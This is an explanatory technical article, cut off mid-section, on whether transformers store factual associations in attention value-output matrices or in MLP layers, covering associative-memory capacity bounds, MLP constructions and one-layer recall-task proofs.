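# Whether attention or feed-forward layers store facts in transformers: toy recall tasks and pretrained models

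## What it means for an attention or feed-forward layer to store a fact

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and they produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". That word isn't in the prompt, so the association must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the weights are in a stack of layers, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers have looked for facts in both parts, using small models that allow exact proofs and pretrained models such as GPT-2, and the two sets of results do not obviously agree.

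In this literature, a fact is a mapping from a subject and a relation to one answer, such as (France, capital) → Paris. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, write it as a function from subject-relation pairs to answers and leave out relations with several correct answers, such as (France, city), where Paris and Toulouse would both be correct. Papers on pretrained models mostly use an equivalent triple of subject, relation and "object" or "attribute". The mapping doesn't have to be true, so a model could store (France, capital) → Lyon in the same way. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that the connections a model forms in training can be wrong.

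### One prompt through one layer

Suppose each word of the prompt is one token. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of d numbers, and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The size d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each position then has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers both take their input from this vector and add their output back to it.

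The model makes its prediction from the last position, "is". An attention head there multiplies the vector at "is" by a query matrix, and the vector at each position up to and including "is" by a key matrix. Each position's score is the dot product of its key vector and the query vector from "is". The softmax function turns the five scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A head suited to this prompt would put about half its weight on "capital", half on "France" and almost none elsewhere.

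What the head adds to the vector at "is" depends on two further matrices, value and output, whose product is the value-output matrix W_OV. With the weights above, the head writes

½ W_OV x_capital + ½ W_OV x_France,

where x is the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues stress how cleanly the two jobs come apart: the query-key matrices settle where a head reads, and the value-output matrix settles what it writes once it has read there. A layer runs many heads side by side and adds up their outputs.

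The MLP then multiplies the vector at "is" by one matrix to get a longer list of m numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. It has no access to other positions, so it can use "France" only if attention has already moved information about "France" to "is". Finally, the unembedding gives each token in the vocabulary a score, the dot product between that token's output vector and the final vector at "is". The model predicts the token with the highest score, and the margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers.

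"Paris" could enter this path at two points. The value-output matrix could write a vector that points towards Paris when the head attends to "France" and "capital". Or it could copy the vectors for those two words, and the MLP could turn their sum into the vector for Paris. The query-key matrices only determine which positions the head attends to, so they add nothing that points towards Paris, even though the answer may depend heavily on those positions.

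One reason to suspect that MLPs store facts is that they have more weights than attention, though capacity is only weak evidence of storage. In the standard proportions that Nichani and colleagues cite, a layer has 8d² MLP weights and 4d² attention weights. Only half of the attention weights, 2d², are in the value and output matrices, which could write an answer. Beckmann uses a similar count to argue that most recall happens in MLPs, but grants that attention heads can also recall facts.

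### A matrix as a memory

The simplest picture of storage is the associative memory: weights that return a stored output vector when given its input vector. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built one from a single matrix, and John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described a network that recovers a whole memory from a large enough part of it. Kohonen's version is the one that transformer theory uses. In the notation of Nichani and colleagues it is

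W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ,

where e_x is the vector for input x, f(x) is the answer that belongs to x, u_f(x) is that answer's output vector, and the sum runs over all stored facts. Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of e. Multiplying such a term by a vector z gives u scaled by the dot product of e and z, so a term responds to z only as far as z resembles its own input.

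Two facts in two dimensions are enough to see this work. Keep the relation fixed at "capital", so that the country alone can be the input, and let

- France = (1, 0) and Italy = (0, 1) be the input vectors,
- Paris = (0, 1) and Rome = (1, 0) be the output vectors.

The outer product of Paris and France is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The outer product of Rome and Italy has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their sum, W, has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying W by France gives (0, 1), which is the vector for Paris, so Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.

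The margin shrinks when the two inputs overlap. Suppose Italy is instead (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but has a dot product of 0.6 with France. W becomes the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and France now returns (0.6, 1). Paris still scores 1, but Rome scores 0.6, so the margin drops from 1 to 0.4. Kohonen called this error crosstalk and showed that recall is perfect when the input vectors are orthogonal, meaning their dot products are all zero.

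A matrix can store far more than d facts, even though only d vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, because the correct answer only has to score highest. Two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product of around 1/√d, about 0.03 when d is 1,000, so each stored fact disturbs the others only slightly. Superposition means adding several vectors, or several outer products, in one space, where they remain recoverable because they are nearly orthogonal.

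The residual stream is a superposition as well. After the attention head has run, the vector at "is" contains something of "is", "capital" and "France" all at once. A matrix W applied to France + capital gives W applied to France plus W applied to capital. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) observes that a linear memory therefore cannot give the pair a new output vector of its own. "France" contributes the same vector whether it appears with "capital" or with "language". A linear memory can still recall Paris if both parts favour it, since Paris can then have the highest total score, and storage in attention alone relies on this. An MLP has no such restriction, because its nonlinear function lets a hidden unit respond strongly to France and capital together and weakly to either by itself.

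*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) defines an MLP as storing (France, capital) → Paris if, when its input is the sum of the embeddings of "France" and "capital", its output has a larger dot product with the embedding of "Paris" than with that of any other token. The definition does not require a minimum margin or specify how the weights came to produce this output.

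Much of this way of reading transformer weights comes from Bietti and colleagues, who also gave a reason to think that training produces such memories. Suppose a single matrix sits between fixed input and output embeddings and is trained by gradient descent (small repeated changes to the weights that reduce the prediction error). Each step adds outer products of output and input embeddings, weighted by how far the model's predicted probability falls short of the true one. In that setting, training therefore produces roughly the sum above. Real models train their embeddings and all their layers together, and the match is less exact even in small models. In Bietti and colleagues' two-layer model, an attention matrix and the feed-forward matrix each moved towards the expected memory, then moved somewhat away from it later in training as they began to compete.

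The word "memory" can also be a little misleading. Any matrix is a sum of outer products, and Beckmann points out that the same multiplication can be read as detecting a pattern in the input or as retrieving a stored vector, with no mathematical difference between the two. Calling a matrix a store of facts is informative only if the model actually produces the input vectors and the outputs decode to the right answers.

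### Three questions about storage

"The MLP stores the fact" can be an answer to any of these:

1. Which weights could hold the fact?
2. Which weights does training fill with it?
3. Which activations carry it when the model recalls it?

Activations are the vectors a model computes while processing a particular prompt, such as the running vector at "is". The weights are the same whether or not the prompt mentions France. Beckmann compares this difference to philosophers' distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which the person is thinking about at the moment.

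A proof can show that weights could store a set of facts by giving specific matrices that return every answer. The proof holds whether or not training would find those matrices. One task can have several such solutions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives one construction in which attention only averages the tokens and an MLP selects the answer, and another with one attention head per relation and no MLP.

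If changing some of a pretrained model's weights makes it give a new answer, those weights can evidently hold a fact, but they may not have held the old one. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited single MLP layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. At every layer they tried except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, even where other measurements had found little trace of the fact. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

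To find out which weights training stores facts in, one has to train a model and then test its parts separately, or train it with a part frozen or missing. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trains a small model on one set of sequences, then on another set until the model has forgotten the first. It then combines the new attention weights with the MLP weights saved before the switch. If the MLP held the old sequences, the combined model should recall them at better than chance.

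The difference between what a layer could do and what it does is also a practical problem. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) places MLPs that already store a set of facts inside a transformer, and needs a special measure to check that the transformer uses them instead of memorising the facts again in its attention weights. After several changes to the architecture, the transformers did use the MLPs, with over 99 per cent accuracy on that measure. One change was to fix the value and output matrices so that they pass vectors through unaltered, which removes the obvious place in attention to store a fact.

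Evidence about activations comes from interventions while the model runs. In causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts the subject in the prompt, restores one internal activation to its original value, and measures how far the right answer recovers. In a knockout, the experimenter blocks a module's output or an attention connection and measures how much the prediction worsens. The great advantage of both methods over proofs and toy training runs is that they work on pretrained models of realistic size. If restoring an MLP's output brings back the answer "Paris", that output evidently carried what the later layers needed, but the MLP may have retrieved it from its own weights or reworked information that an earlier layer had already supplied.

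Knockouts can also understate a module's role. Blocking a module that holds a fact might do little visible damage, because the model may reach the same answer by another path. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for such paths through the layers and found them in 80.1 per cent of cases in a Llama model and 82.7 per cent in a Qwen model.

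### The two claims

Nichani and colleagues prove that a single layer can answer every question in an artificial recall task if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, provided attention is large enough to pick out the subject and relation. The small models they trained could also make up for fewer weights of one kind with more of the other. These results mainly show which layers could hold a fact, with some evidence about what training does.

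The usual claim about pretrained models is that MLPs store factual associations and attention moves them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, repeats this account as a settled finding, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP site and late attention site in all four models it traced. This evidence is mostly about activations, and storage in MLP weights is an inference from it. Meng and colleagues saw that the inference needed more evidence, and edited MLP weights to test it.

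Even in these models, attention may do more than move information. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) agree in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that early MLPs add related information to the subject's vector, but they found that the attention heads that extract the answer often have subject-answer mappings in their own weights.

So the two claims can both be true. They would conflict if training a large model on ordinary text left almost no facts in its attention weights, for some reason that doesn't apply to the toy models, or if it stored facts in both the attention and feed-forward layers and the interventions detected storage in only one of them. Nichani and colleagues leave open how much larger models use constructions like theirs, and whether probing can show which matrices store a given fact.

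## How many facts a single weight matrix or a single MLP can hold

The number of facts a matrix or an MLP can store is easiest to calculate in isolation, with no prompt and no attention. Each fact then has its own input vector, such as one representing "France" and "capital" together, and the matrix or MLP recalls the fact if the right answer scores higher than every other answer. Its storage capacity is the largest number of facts it can recall in this way. Nichani and colleagues proved that this capacity grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights for both matrices and MLPs, and later work has made that result much more precise.

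### Cross-talk in a single matrix

Suppose there are N facts, each with a different answer, and all the input and output vectors are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The matrix is the sum of outer products from the previous section, W = Σ u_f(z) e_zᵀ. When it receives the input e_x, the score of answer y is

u_yᵀ W e_x = Σ (u_y · u_f(z)) (e_z · e_x),

where the sum runs over all stored inputs z. For the right answer, the term with z = x is exactly 1. Nearly every other term multiplies two dot products between unrelated vectors, each around 1/√d in size, so the term is around 1/d. These terms are as likely to be negative as positive and largely cancel, which means that N of them add up to about √N/d, not N/d. The right answer therefore scores 1, give or take √N/d, and a wrong answer scores 0, give or take √N/d. The cross-talk stays below 1 until N reaches d², the number of weights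 in the matrix.

With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the cross-talk is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Nichani and colleagues calculate that the margin between the right answer and any one wrong answer averages exactly 1, with a variance of about 2/d + 2N/d². Here the variance is about 0.022, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15. A wrong answer therefore scores higher than the right one only if the margin falls almost seven standard deviations below its average. There are about 100 million pairs of an input and a wrong answer, but if the margins follow a bell curve, the chance that even one is negative is below one in a thousand.

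The number of wrong answers also keeps N from quite reaching d². For each input, the correct answer must score higher than all N − 1 wrong ones. Among N scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest is usually around σ√(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 facts this is 0.43, well below the correct answer's score of about 1. For 100,000 facts the cross-talk σ is 0.32 and the largest wrong score is about 1.5, so most inputs return a wrong answer.

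Orthogonal embeddings would remove the cross-talk but limit the matrix to N = d facts, or 1,000 for the same million weights. Random vectors cause a small error in every score, but they let the matrix hold at least ten times as many facts.

### The exact limit for a matrix

The first proof guaranteed perfect recall only when d² exceeds N(log N)⁴ by a large enough constant factor. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for random embeddings, d² = 2N log N. Once d is large enough, a matrix that recalls every fact almost certainly exists if d² is larger than this limit by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly does not if d² is smaller. The plain sum of outer products needs four times as many weights, d² = 8N log N. For d = 1,000, the two formulas give about 46,500 facts for the best matrix and 13,200 for the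 plain sum.

The factor of four comes from a small share of facts whose right answers score well below 1 in the plain sum, because cross-talk also shifts the right answer's score. To correct these, Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small fraction of the dimensions and build the plain sum in the rest. They then find the facts whose margins are too small and use the reserved dimensions to add an extra outer product for each.

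Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently reached the same limit using a method from statistical physics, and compared it with matrices trained by gradient descent. The trained matrices clearly outperformed the plain sum, but in a different way from the repair. Training left the spread of the wrong scores unchanged and raised the right scores to just above the usual level of the largest wrong score, with little variation between facts, so few margins were much larger than they needed to be.

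At the sizes they tried, the trained matrices stored somewhat more facts than the formula's limit. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large d, and its error shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/log N. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3N log log N to the required d². At d = 1,000, this would raise the limit from 46,500 facts to about 67,000, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for any particular matrix.

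The value-output matrix of an attention head is more restricted than these matrices. It is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can write in) is at most the head's internal size. Nichani and colleagues show that a matrix of rank m can store a number of facts nearly proportional to md. Giorlandino and colleagues give more precise figures for ranks that are a fixed fraction of d: N log N can reach 0.5d² at full rank, 0.46d² at half rank and 0.31d² at quarter rank. The two factors of a quarter-rank matrix contain half as many numbers as the full matrix and hold 62 per cent as much, so low rank does not reduce storage per weight here. These amounts are achievable, but it is not known whether a low-rank matrix could store more, because the matching upper limit is proved only for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of wrong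 answers.

These limits all assume that every right answer must rank first. If it only has to rank near the top, the logarithm disappears and N can grow in proportion to d². Barnfield and colleagues also derive a formula for this case. For the top 1 per cent of answers, it gives N = 0.12d², or about 123,000 facts at d = 1,000, with a vanishing share of exceptions. They suggest that such rough recall could still be useful if later layers refine it. An attention matrix in a transformer could therefore narrow down the answer even if it couldn't single it out.

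### When many inputs share an answer

So far every fact has had its own answer, but in real relations many inputs often share one. For example, (France, continent), (Italy, continent) and dozens of similar inputs all have the answer Europe.

Suppose that K stored inputs share the answer Europe, and that the matrix receives an unrelated input. Each of the K outer products then adds the vector for Europe, scaled by a dot product of around 1/√d, so the cross-talk on Europe is around √(K/d). If the K answers were distinct, a small dot product between two output vectors would also shrink each contribution, and the cross-talk would be much smaller, around √K/d.

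If the earlier case of 10,000 facts and d = 1,000 has only 32 possible answers, about 312 inputs share each answer. The margin between the correct answer and a wrong one still averages 1, but its standard deviation rises from 0.15 to about 0.8. A wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one in roughly one comparison in ten, and the correct answer must score higher than all 31 others for each input. The plain sum therefore fails badly, even though there are fewer wrong answers than before.

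A better matrix can't fully fix this. With only two possible answers, the prediction depends only on the sign of (u₁ − u₂)ᵀ W e_x, which is the dot product of the input with a single vector of d numbers. Such a classifier can store a number of random labels proportional to d, a classical result that Giorlandino and colleagues cite. Nichani and colleagues therefore assume distinct answers in their theorem for matrices, and warn that the capacity may otherwise be as low as d.

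### The first proof for an MLP

An MLP with m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs and outputs has 2md weights in its two matrices. Nichani and colleagues prove that such an MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to md. Their proof turns the MLP into an improved version of the matrix memory.

In the outline of their proof, the first layer contains no facts at all. Its rows w_i are random Gaussian vectors, so each hidden unit responds to the input in an arbitrary but fixed way. The facts go into the second layer, where the output vector of hidden unit i is

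v_i = (1/m) Σ h_k(w_i · e_z) u_f(z).

Here h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. These polynomials form a fixed list that begins 1, t, (t² − 1)/√2, and they have a useful property. For two vectors a and b of length 1 and a random Gaussian vector w, the average of h_k(w · a) h_k(w · b) is (a · b)ᵏ, while for two different polynomials the average is zero. Any reasonable σ is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. When the MLP adds up its hidden units, it approximately takes this average, and only the k-th part of σ survives. Up to a constant factor, the output is

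F(e_x) ≈ Σ u_f(z) (e_z · e_x)ᵏ.

This works like the matrix memory, but raises the similarity between two inputs to the power k. The resulting similarity function is called a kernel. An input still matches itself with a strength of 1, but for two unrelated inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the strength falls from about 0.03 to 0.001 for k = 2 and 0.00003 for k = 3. With unlimited width, the number of facts stored could grow as dᵏ⁺¹.

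Width limits how many facts a real MLP can hold. With m hidden units, the sum only estimates the average, and the error adds noise to the margin with variance of about N/(md), up to a constant factor. The proof chooses k just large enough for this noise to dominate the ordinary cross-talk, and the margins then stay positive until N approaches md.

For technical reasons, the full proof instead makes the output vectors v_i random and writes the facts into small adjustments to the first layer, a method known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The capacity is again nearly md, so either of the MLP's two matrices can hold the facts. This version also works when inputs share an answer, because the bound on its noise doesn't depend on how many do.

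The theorem applies only when σ is a polynomial of high enough degree and d is at least some fixed power of N. The smaller that power is, the more logarithmic factors there are in the required number of weights.

Nichani and colleagues tested whether gradient descent reaches these capacities by training matrices and MLPs with fixed random embeddings. The MLPs used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and isn't a polynomial. For each size, they searched for the largest N at which the model got at least 99 per cent of the facts right, whereas the proofs require every fact to be right. N log N grew in proportion to d² for the matrices and to md for the MLPs. For the MLP, this result matters more than the theorem because it shows that the scaling holds with an ordinary activation function and ordinary training.

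### A lower bound from counting

No other design could do much better, for a reason that has nothing to do with vectors. Suppose a memory has P weights of b bits each. It can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. If each of N inputs can have any of M answers, there are M^N possible sets of facts, and each set needs a state of its own. Therefore

bP ≥ N log₂ M.

Storing 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible answers each takes about 133,000 bits. Nichani and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version of this limit, in which a model with fewer bits must make errors on average, and the size of the error depends on how often the facts it can't store come up.

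With a fixed number of bits per weight, the bound requires a number of weights proportional to N log M. If there are as many answers as facts, this becomes N log N, and the number of weights in the best matrix grows at the same rate. At its limit, the best matrix holds about 0.72 bits of answers per weight, compared with about 0.18 for the plain sum. If the number of answers stays fixed, the bound predicts that the logarithmic factor disappears. Nichani and colleagues tested this by training MLPs with 32 possible answers, and the number of facts did grow in proportion to md.

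The claim of "nearly" meeting the bound needs two qualifications. First, the proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, which could in principle contain any amount of information. Nichani and colleagues therefore show that the plain sum still works after rounding, with a number of bits per weight that grows only as log d. Its total in bits is still above the bound by some logarithmic factors. Second, the count leaves out the embeddings, which is fair only if they are fixed before the facts are known. A model that learns its embeddings could store facts there as well.

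### Sharper constructions for the MLP

According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, the theorem for the MLP requires N log¹² M weights, which exceeds this bound by eleven factors of log M. With 10,000 answers, log M is about 9.2, so the eleven factors multiply to around 40 billion. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of any realistic size, although its construction performs much better than the guarantee.

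That paper, from December 2025, was the first of two that closed the gap. Its construction gives each answer a short code of about log M numbers, so the MLP doesn't have to produce the answer's exact output vector, which would take about d weights per fact. The hidden layer maps every input exactly to the code of its answer, and a random matrix then expands the code to d dimensions. Such a random projection almost always preserves which answer scores highest. The construction needs N log M weights, multiplied by a factor that grows if the output vectors are crowded together. In experiments, it needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the earlier construction.

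Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, replaced this with a simpler design that is closer to the original memory. A memory that adds up outer products is usually called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Their MLP is bilinear, meaning each hidden unit multiplies two random projections of the input. The output matrix is a plain sum of outer products between the answers' vectors and the hidden units' responses. On average, the product of two projections gives the kernel (e_z · e_x)², so this is the power memory with k = 2, without Hermite polynomials.

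Their analysis follows the margin, and not only whether the answer is right. Writing K for the kernel, the margin of the right answer over a wrong answer y is the sum of two parts:

- signal: (u_f(x) − u_y) · u_f(x) K(e_x, e_x)
- cross-talk: Σ (u_f(x) − u_y) · u_f(z) K(e_z, e_x), over all z other than x

For random embeddings the signal is close to 1. Garcia and colleagues prove that the cross-talk is small enough for the worst margin to satisfy

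margin ≥ 1 − C √(N log N / (md)),

where C is a constant. The right-hand side is positive once md exceeds C² N log N, so the MLP stores N facts with a number of weights proportional to N log N. That matches the counting bound if one counts weights. If one counts bits, it is a logarithmic factor above. The formula also predicts how much room for error is left when the memory isn't full, which matters inside a transformer, where attention delivers slightly wrong inputs.

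In their experiments they looked for the narrowest MLP that stored every fact in a set, with d between 64 and 128 and up to d² facts. For the same number of facts, the earlier construction of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times more weights than a variant of the theorem's simple random MLP. This variant fits both sets of projections to the facts by least squares and then rescales the hidden units to make them less correlated. It still needed 6 to 10 times more weights than MLPs trained by gradient descent. The constructions explain how capacity grows with size, but trained networks evidently use a more efficient method that nobody has yet written as a formula.

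The paper's title refers to another of its theorems, that an MLP equals a Hebbian memory after a correction for the correlations between its hidden units. The theorem holds for any MLP whose hidden units are not redundant on the stored inputs, and the stored outputs are whatever the MLP already produces, right or wrong. It therefore provides a way to write down an MLP's weights, but it is not evidence that training arrived at them by adding up facts.

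Random embeddings are a bigger worry, because the vectors in real language models tend to cluster. Garcia and colleagues extend their bound to arbitrary vectors. The bound then depends on how crowded the inputs and outputs are and on whether similar inputs have similar outputs. They also took input and output vectors from an MLP in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, and built MLPs to store up to 16,384 of these pairs. The number of weights still grew roughly as N log N, which shows that the scaling holds for realistic vectors, although these pairs come from ordinary running text and are not facts in the sense used here.

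### Comparing the matrix and the MLP

When the inputs are random and every fact has its own answer, a matrix and an MLP need almost the same number of weights, up to constants and logarithms. They differ more in what the proofs assume about the facts:

| Memory | Weights needed for N facts | Input vectors | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single matrix (Barnfield and colleagues) | 2N log N | random | all different |
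| First MLP construction (Nichani and colleagues) | N times a power of log N | random | may repeat |
| MLP with short codes (*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*) | proportional to N log M, more if output vectors are crowded | almost any | may repeat |
| Bilinear MLP (Garcia and colleagues) | proportional to N log N | random, or others at a higher cost | all different |

An MLP's advantage over a matrix is more in the kinds of facts it can store than in how many it can store per weight. It can handle thousands of inputs that share a few answers, where a matrix would waste most of its weights. It can also respond to a combination such as France and capital. That difficulty doesn't arise in the calculations for a matrix, because they give every pair its own unrelated input vector.

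Capacity alone is therefore a poor reason to expect that only MLPs store facts. In a layer of standard proportions, attention would still hold a fifth of the facts if training used its value and output matrices as efficiently as the MLP.

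## Storing the facts in attention or in the MLP: two constructions for a one-layer transformer

The capacity results for a single matrix or MLP assume that each fact has its own clean input vector. In a prompt, the subject and the relation are two separate tokens among many others, and attention has to find them before the model can look up the answer. Nichani and colleagues designed an artificial recall task that includes this step. They prove that a single layer can solve it perfectly by giving two constructions, one that stores the facts in the value-output matrices and one that stores them in the MLP.

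### The recall task

The task has S subjects and R relations, and each subject-relation pair has exactly one answer, so there are SR facts. Each relation has a set of possible answers, such as all the capitals for "capital", and D is the size of the largest set. Nichani and colleagues assume that no answer belongs to two relations.

Each prompt has T tokens. A random subject and a random relation go into two random positions, random noise tokens fill the other positions, and a special end token comes last. For example, an eight-token prompt could be "noise, noise, France, noise, capital, noise, noise, end", and the model has to predict "Paris" at the end token. The model has no information about positions, so the order of "France" and "capital" doesn't affect its prediction.

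Every token has a fixed random embedding of length 1 in d dimensions, which also serves as its output vector. The layer has H attention heads, whose query, key and value vectors each have d_h dimensions, and an MLP with m hidden units. That makes 4Hdd_h attention weights and 2md MLP weights. The model solves the task only if the right answer scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary for every possible prompt.

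### How attention filters out the noise

The query-key matrices do the same job in both constructions. Each head has a list of tokens to look for, made up of either subjects or relations. The product of its key and query matrices is approximately

β (Σ e_z + ½ e_end) e_endᵀ,

where e_z is the embedding of token z, the sum runs over the tokens on the list, and β is a large number. This is itself a small associative memory. Given the end token, it returns the sum of all the listed tokens. The attention score of a position is the dot product of this sum and the embedding at that position, which is about β for a listed token, β/2 for the end token and 0 for anything else.

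Suppose a head that lists countries is given a 32-token prompt containing "France". With β = 10, France scores 10, the end token scores 5 and the other 30 tokens score around 0. After the softmax, France gets 99.2 per cent of the attention. With β = 4, it would get only 59 per cent, because the small weights on the other 30 tokens add up. The proof lets β grow without limit so that the head attends only to France.

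The ½ in the formula gives the end token the highest score when a prompt contains none of the head's listed tokens, so the head attends to the end token. The value-output matrix maps the end token to zero, so the head adds nothing to the output. Only the heads that list a prompt's subject or relation therefore affect the output.

A large set of subjects needs several heads because the length of each head's list is limited. If a list has L tokens, the cross-talk on an unrelated token's score is around β√(L/d), which must stay well below the β/2 gap between a listed token and the end token. The list must therefore be shorter than d by a logarithmic factor. The proof also puts subjects and relations on separate lists, so that no head has to divide its attention between them.

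### Attention-only: the answer on both lists

In the attention-only construction, the value-output matrix of a head turns each listed token into the sum of all the answers that go with it. For a subject, these are its answers under all R relations. For a relation, they are its answers for all subjects. Two countries and two relations are enough to show how this works:

| Token in the prompt | What its head writes |
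|---|---|
| France | Paris + euro |
| Japan | Tokyo + yen |
| capital | Paris + Tokyo |
| currency | euro + yen |

For a prompt with "France" and "capital", the two heads together write Paris + euro + Paris + Tokyo. Paris appears twice, euro and Tokyo once each, and yen not at all. Replacing "capital" with "currency" makes euro appear twice, and Paris and yen once each. Only the right answer appears twice, because it is the only one linked to both words. The model has one link from "France" to Paris and another from "capital" to Paris, but no weight that links the pair (France, capital) to Paris.

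With more countries and relations, the right answer still has two votes and every wrong answer has at most one, so the margin is 1 before cross-talk. Nichani and colleagues choose the sizes so that cross-talk changes each head's contribution to a score by at most 1/5. The right answer then scores at least 4/5 + 4/5 = 8/5, and a wrong answer at most 6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5.

There are two sources of cross-talk, and each leads to a condition on size:

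- **Long sums of answers.** A subject's head writes R vectors at once, and a relation's head writes up to D. An unrelated answer picks up a score of around √(R/d) from one and √(D/d) from the other. The embedding dimension d must therefore be larger than both R and D.
- **Many tokens in one head.** The value-output matrix of a head has rank d_h at most, and the tokens it stores disturb each other by around √(L/d_h). A head can therefore store roughly d_h tokens. To cover all subjects and relations, the internal sizes of the heads must add up to at least S + R.

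Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem says that attention alone can store all SR facts if

d ≥ max(R, D) and Hd_h ≥ S + R.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) gives a variant in which the relation head still writes every answer of the right type, but the subject head subtracts every answer that does not belong to the subject. For "France" and "capital", Paris scores 1, Tokyo and euro score 0, and yen scores −1. Each score is one lower than before, so the margin is the same.

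They also trained an attention-only model with three heads on a similar task. One head's output closely matched the predicted sum of all answers of the right type, and another's matched the predicted subtraction. With a different random seed, training could instead produce a model closer to the one with votes in favour. Training can therefore produce something like either version, at least in a model without an MLP.

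Their embeddings are orthogonal, however, so there is no cross-talk and the number of vectors in a sum doesn't matter. With random embeddings, votes against answers would create much more cross-talk. In a task with 5,000 answers and ten relations, a subject head would have to subtract 4,990 vectors at once, whereas the original construction adds ten.

### When two answers tie

The vote count fails if two relations share answers. Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, and Schubert was born in Vienna. The head for "birthplace" must write both cities, since Mozart was born in one and Schubert in the other. The head for "Mozart" also writes both, because he was born in one and died in the other. For a prompt with "Mozart" and "birthplace", Salzburg and Vienna therefore tie with two votes each.

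The assumption of disjoint answer sets rules this out. If no city could be both a birthplace and a place of death, Vienna would be on Mozart's list only as a place of death, and the head for "birthplace" would not write it. The right answer would then be the only one on both lists, as the proof requires.

Some overlaps are harmless. "Capital" and "largest city" share the answer Paris, but France is the only country with Paris on its list, and Paris is the right answer for France under both relations. A tie occurs only if some subject has the shared answer under one relation and a different answer under the other. Mozart is such a case, and there are many others among birthplaces, places of death, homes and workplaces.

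Unequal votes might seem to offer a way out. If the head for "birthplace" wrote Salzburg slightly more strongly than Vienna, the model would get Mozart's birthplace right. But it would also have to get the opposite case right, a person born in Vienna who died in Salzburg. Let M(x) be the score that "Mozart" adds to city x, and let b(x) and p(x) be the scores that "birthplace" and "place of death" add. The two facts about Mozart require

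- M(Salzburg) + b(Salzburg) > M(Vienna) + b(Vienna)
- M(Vienna) + p(Vienna) > M(Salzburg) + p(Salzburg)

Adding the two lines removes Mozart from the comparison and leaves

b(Salzburg) + p(Vienna) > b(Vienna) + p(Salzburg).

The same calculation for the other person gives the reverse inequality, so no choice of scores can satisfy both. This obstacle applies to any model in which the subject and the relation each add a fixed vector to the output, no matter how many heads it has or how large d is. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, which lets all relations share one set of answers, avoids the problem by storing the facts in the token embeddings.

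Nichani and colleagues also proved that gradient descent in very small steps trains a simplified attention head to zero error on the task. The head has no softmax, and the embeddings are orthogonal. The proof again relies on disjoint answers, which ensure that every wrong answer is missing from either the subject's list or the relation's list.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that, with far more subjects than relations, this model learns the relations' votes first. Each relation appears in many more training prompts than each subject, so its weights grow faster. For a while, the model therefore responds to "France" and "capital" with the capital of a random country, which they regard as a form of hallucination. The proof assumes orthogonal embeddings, which require d to be as large as the vocabulary, so it shows that training can find the two votes but not that it can store them compactly.

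### Attention copies and the MLP looks up the pair

In the MLP construction, the heads filter out the noise as before, but their value-output matrices only copy token vectors instead of storing answers. One head can copy at most d_h dimensions, so each list of tokens goes to a group of about d/d_h heads. The groups for subjects copy into one half of the d dimensions, and the groups for relations copy into the other half. The MLP receives the sum of a shortened "France" vector and a shortened "capital" vector, which do not overlap.

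The MLP is a version of the power memory from the previous section, with one power for the subject and one for the relation. Up to a constant factor, its output for subject s and relation r is

F ≈ Σ e_a(s′,r′) (s · s′)ᵖ (r · r′)ᵏ,

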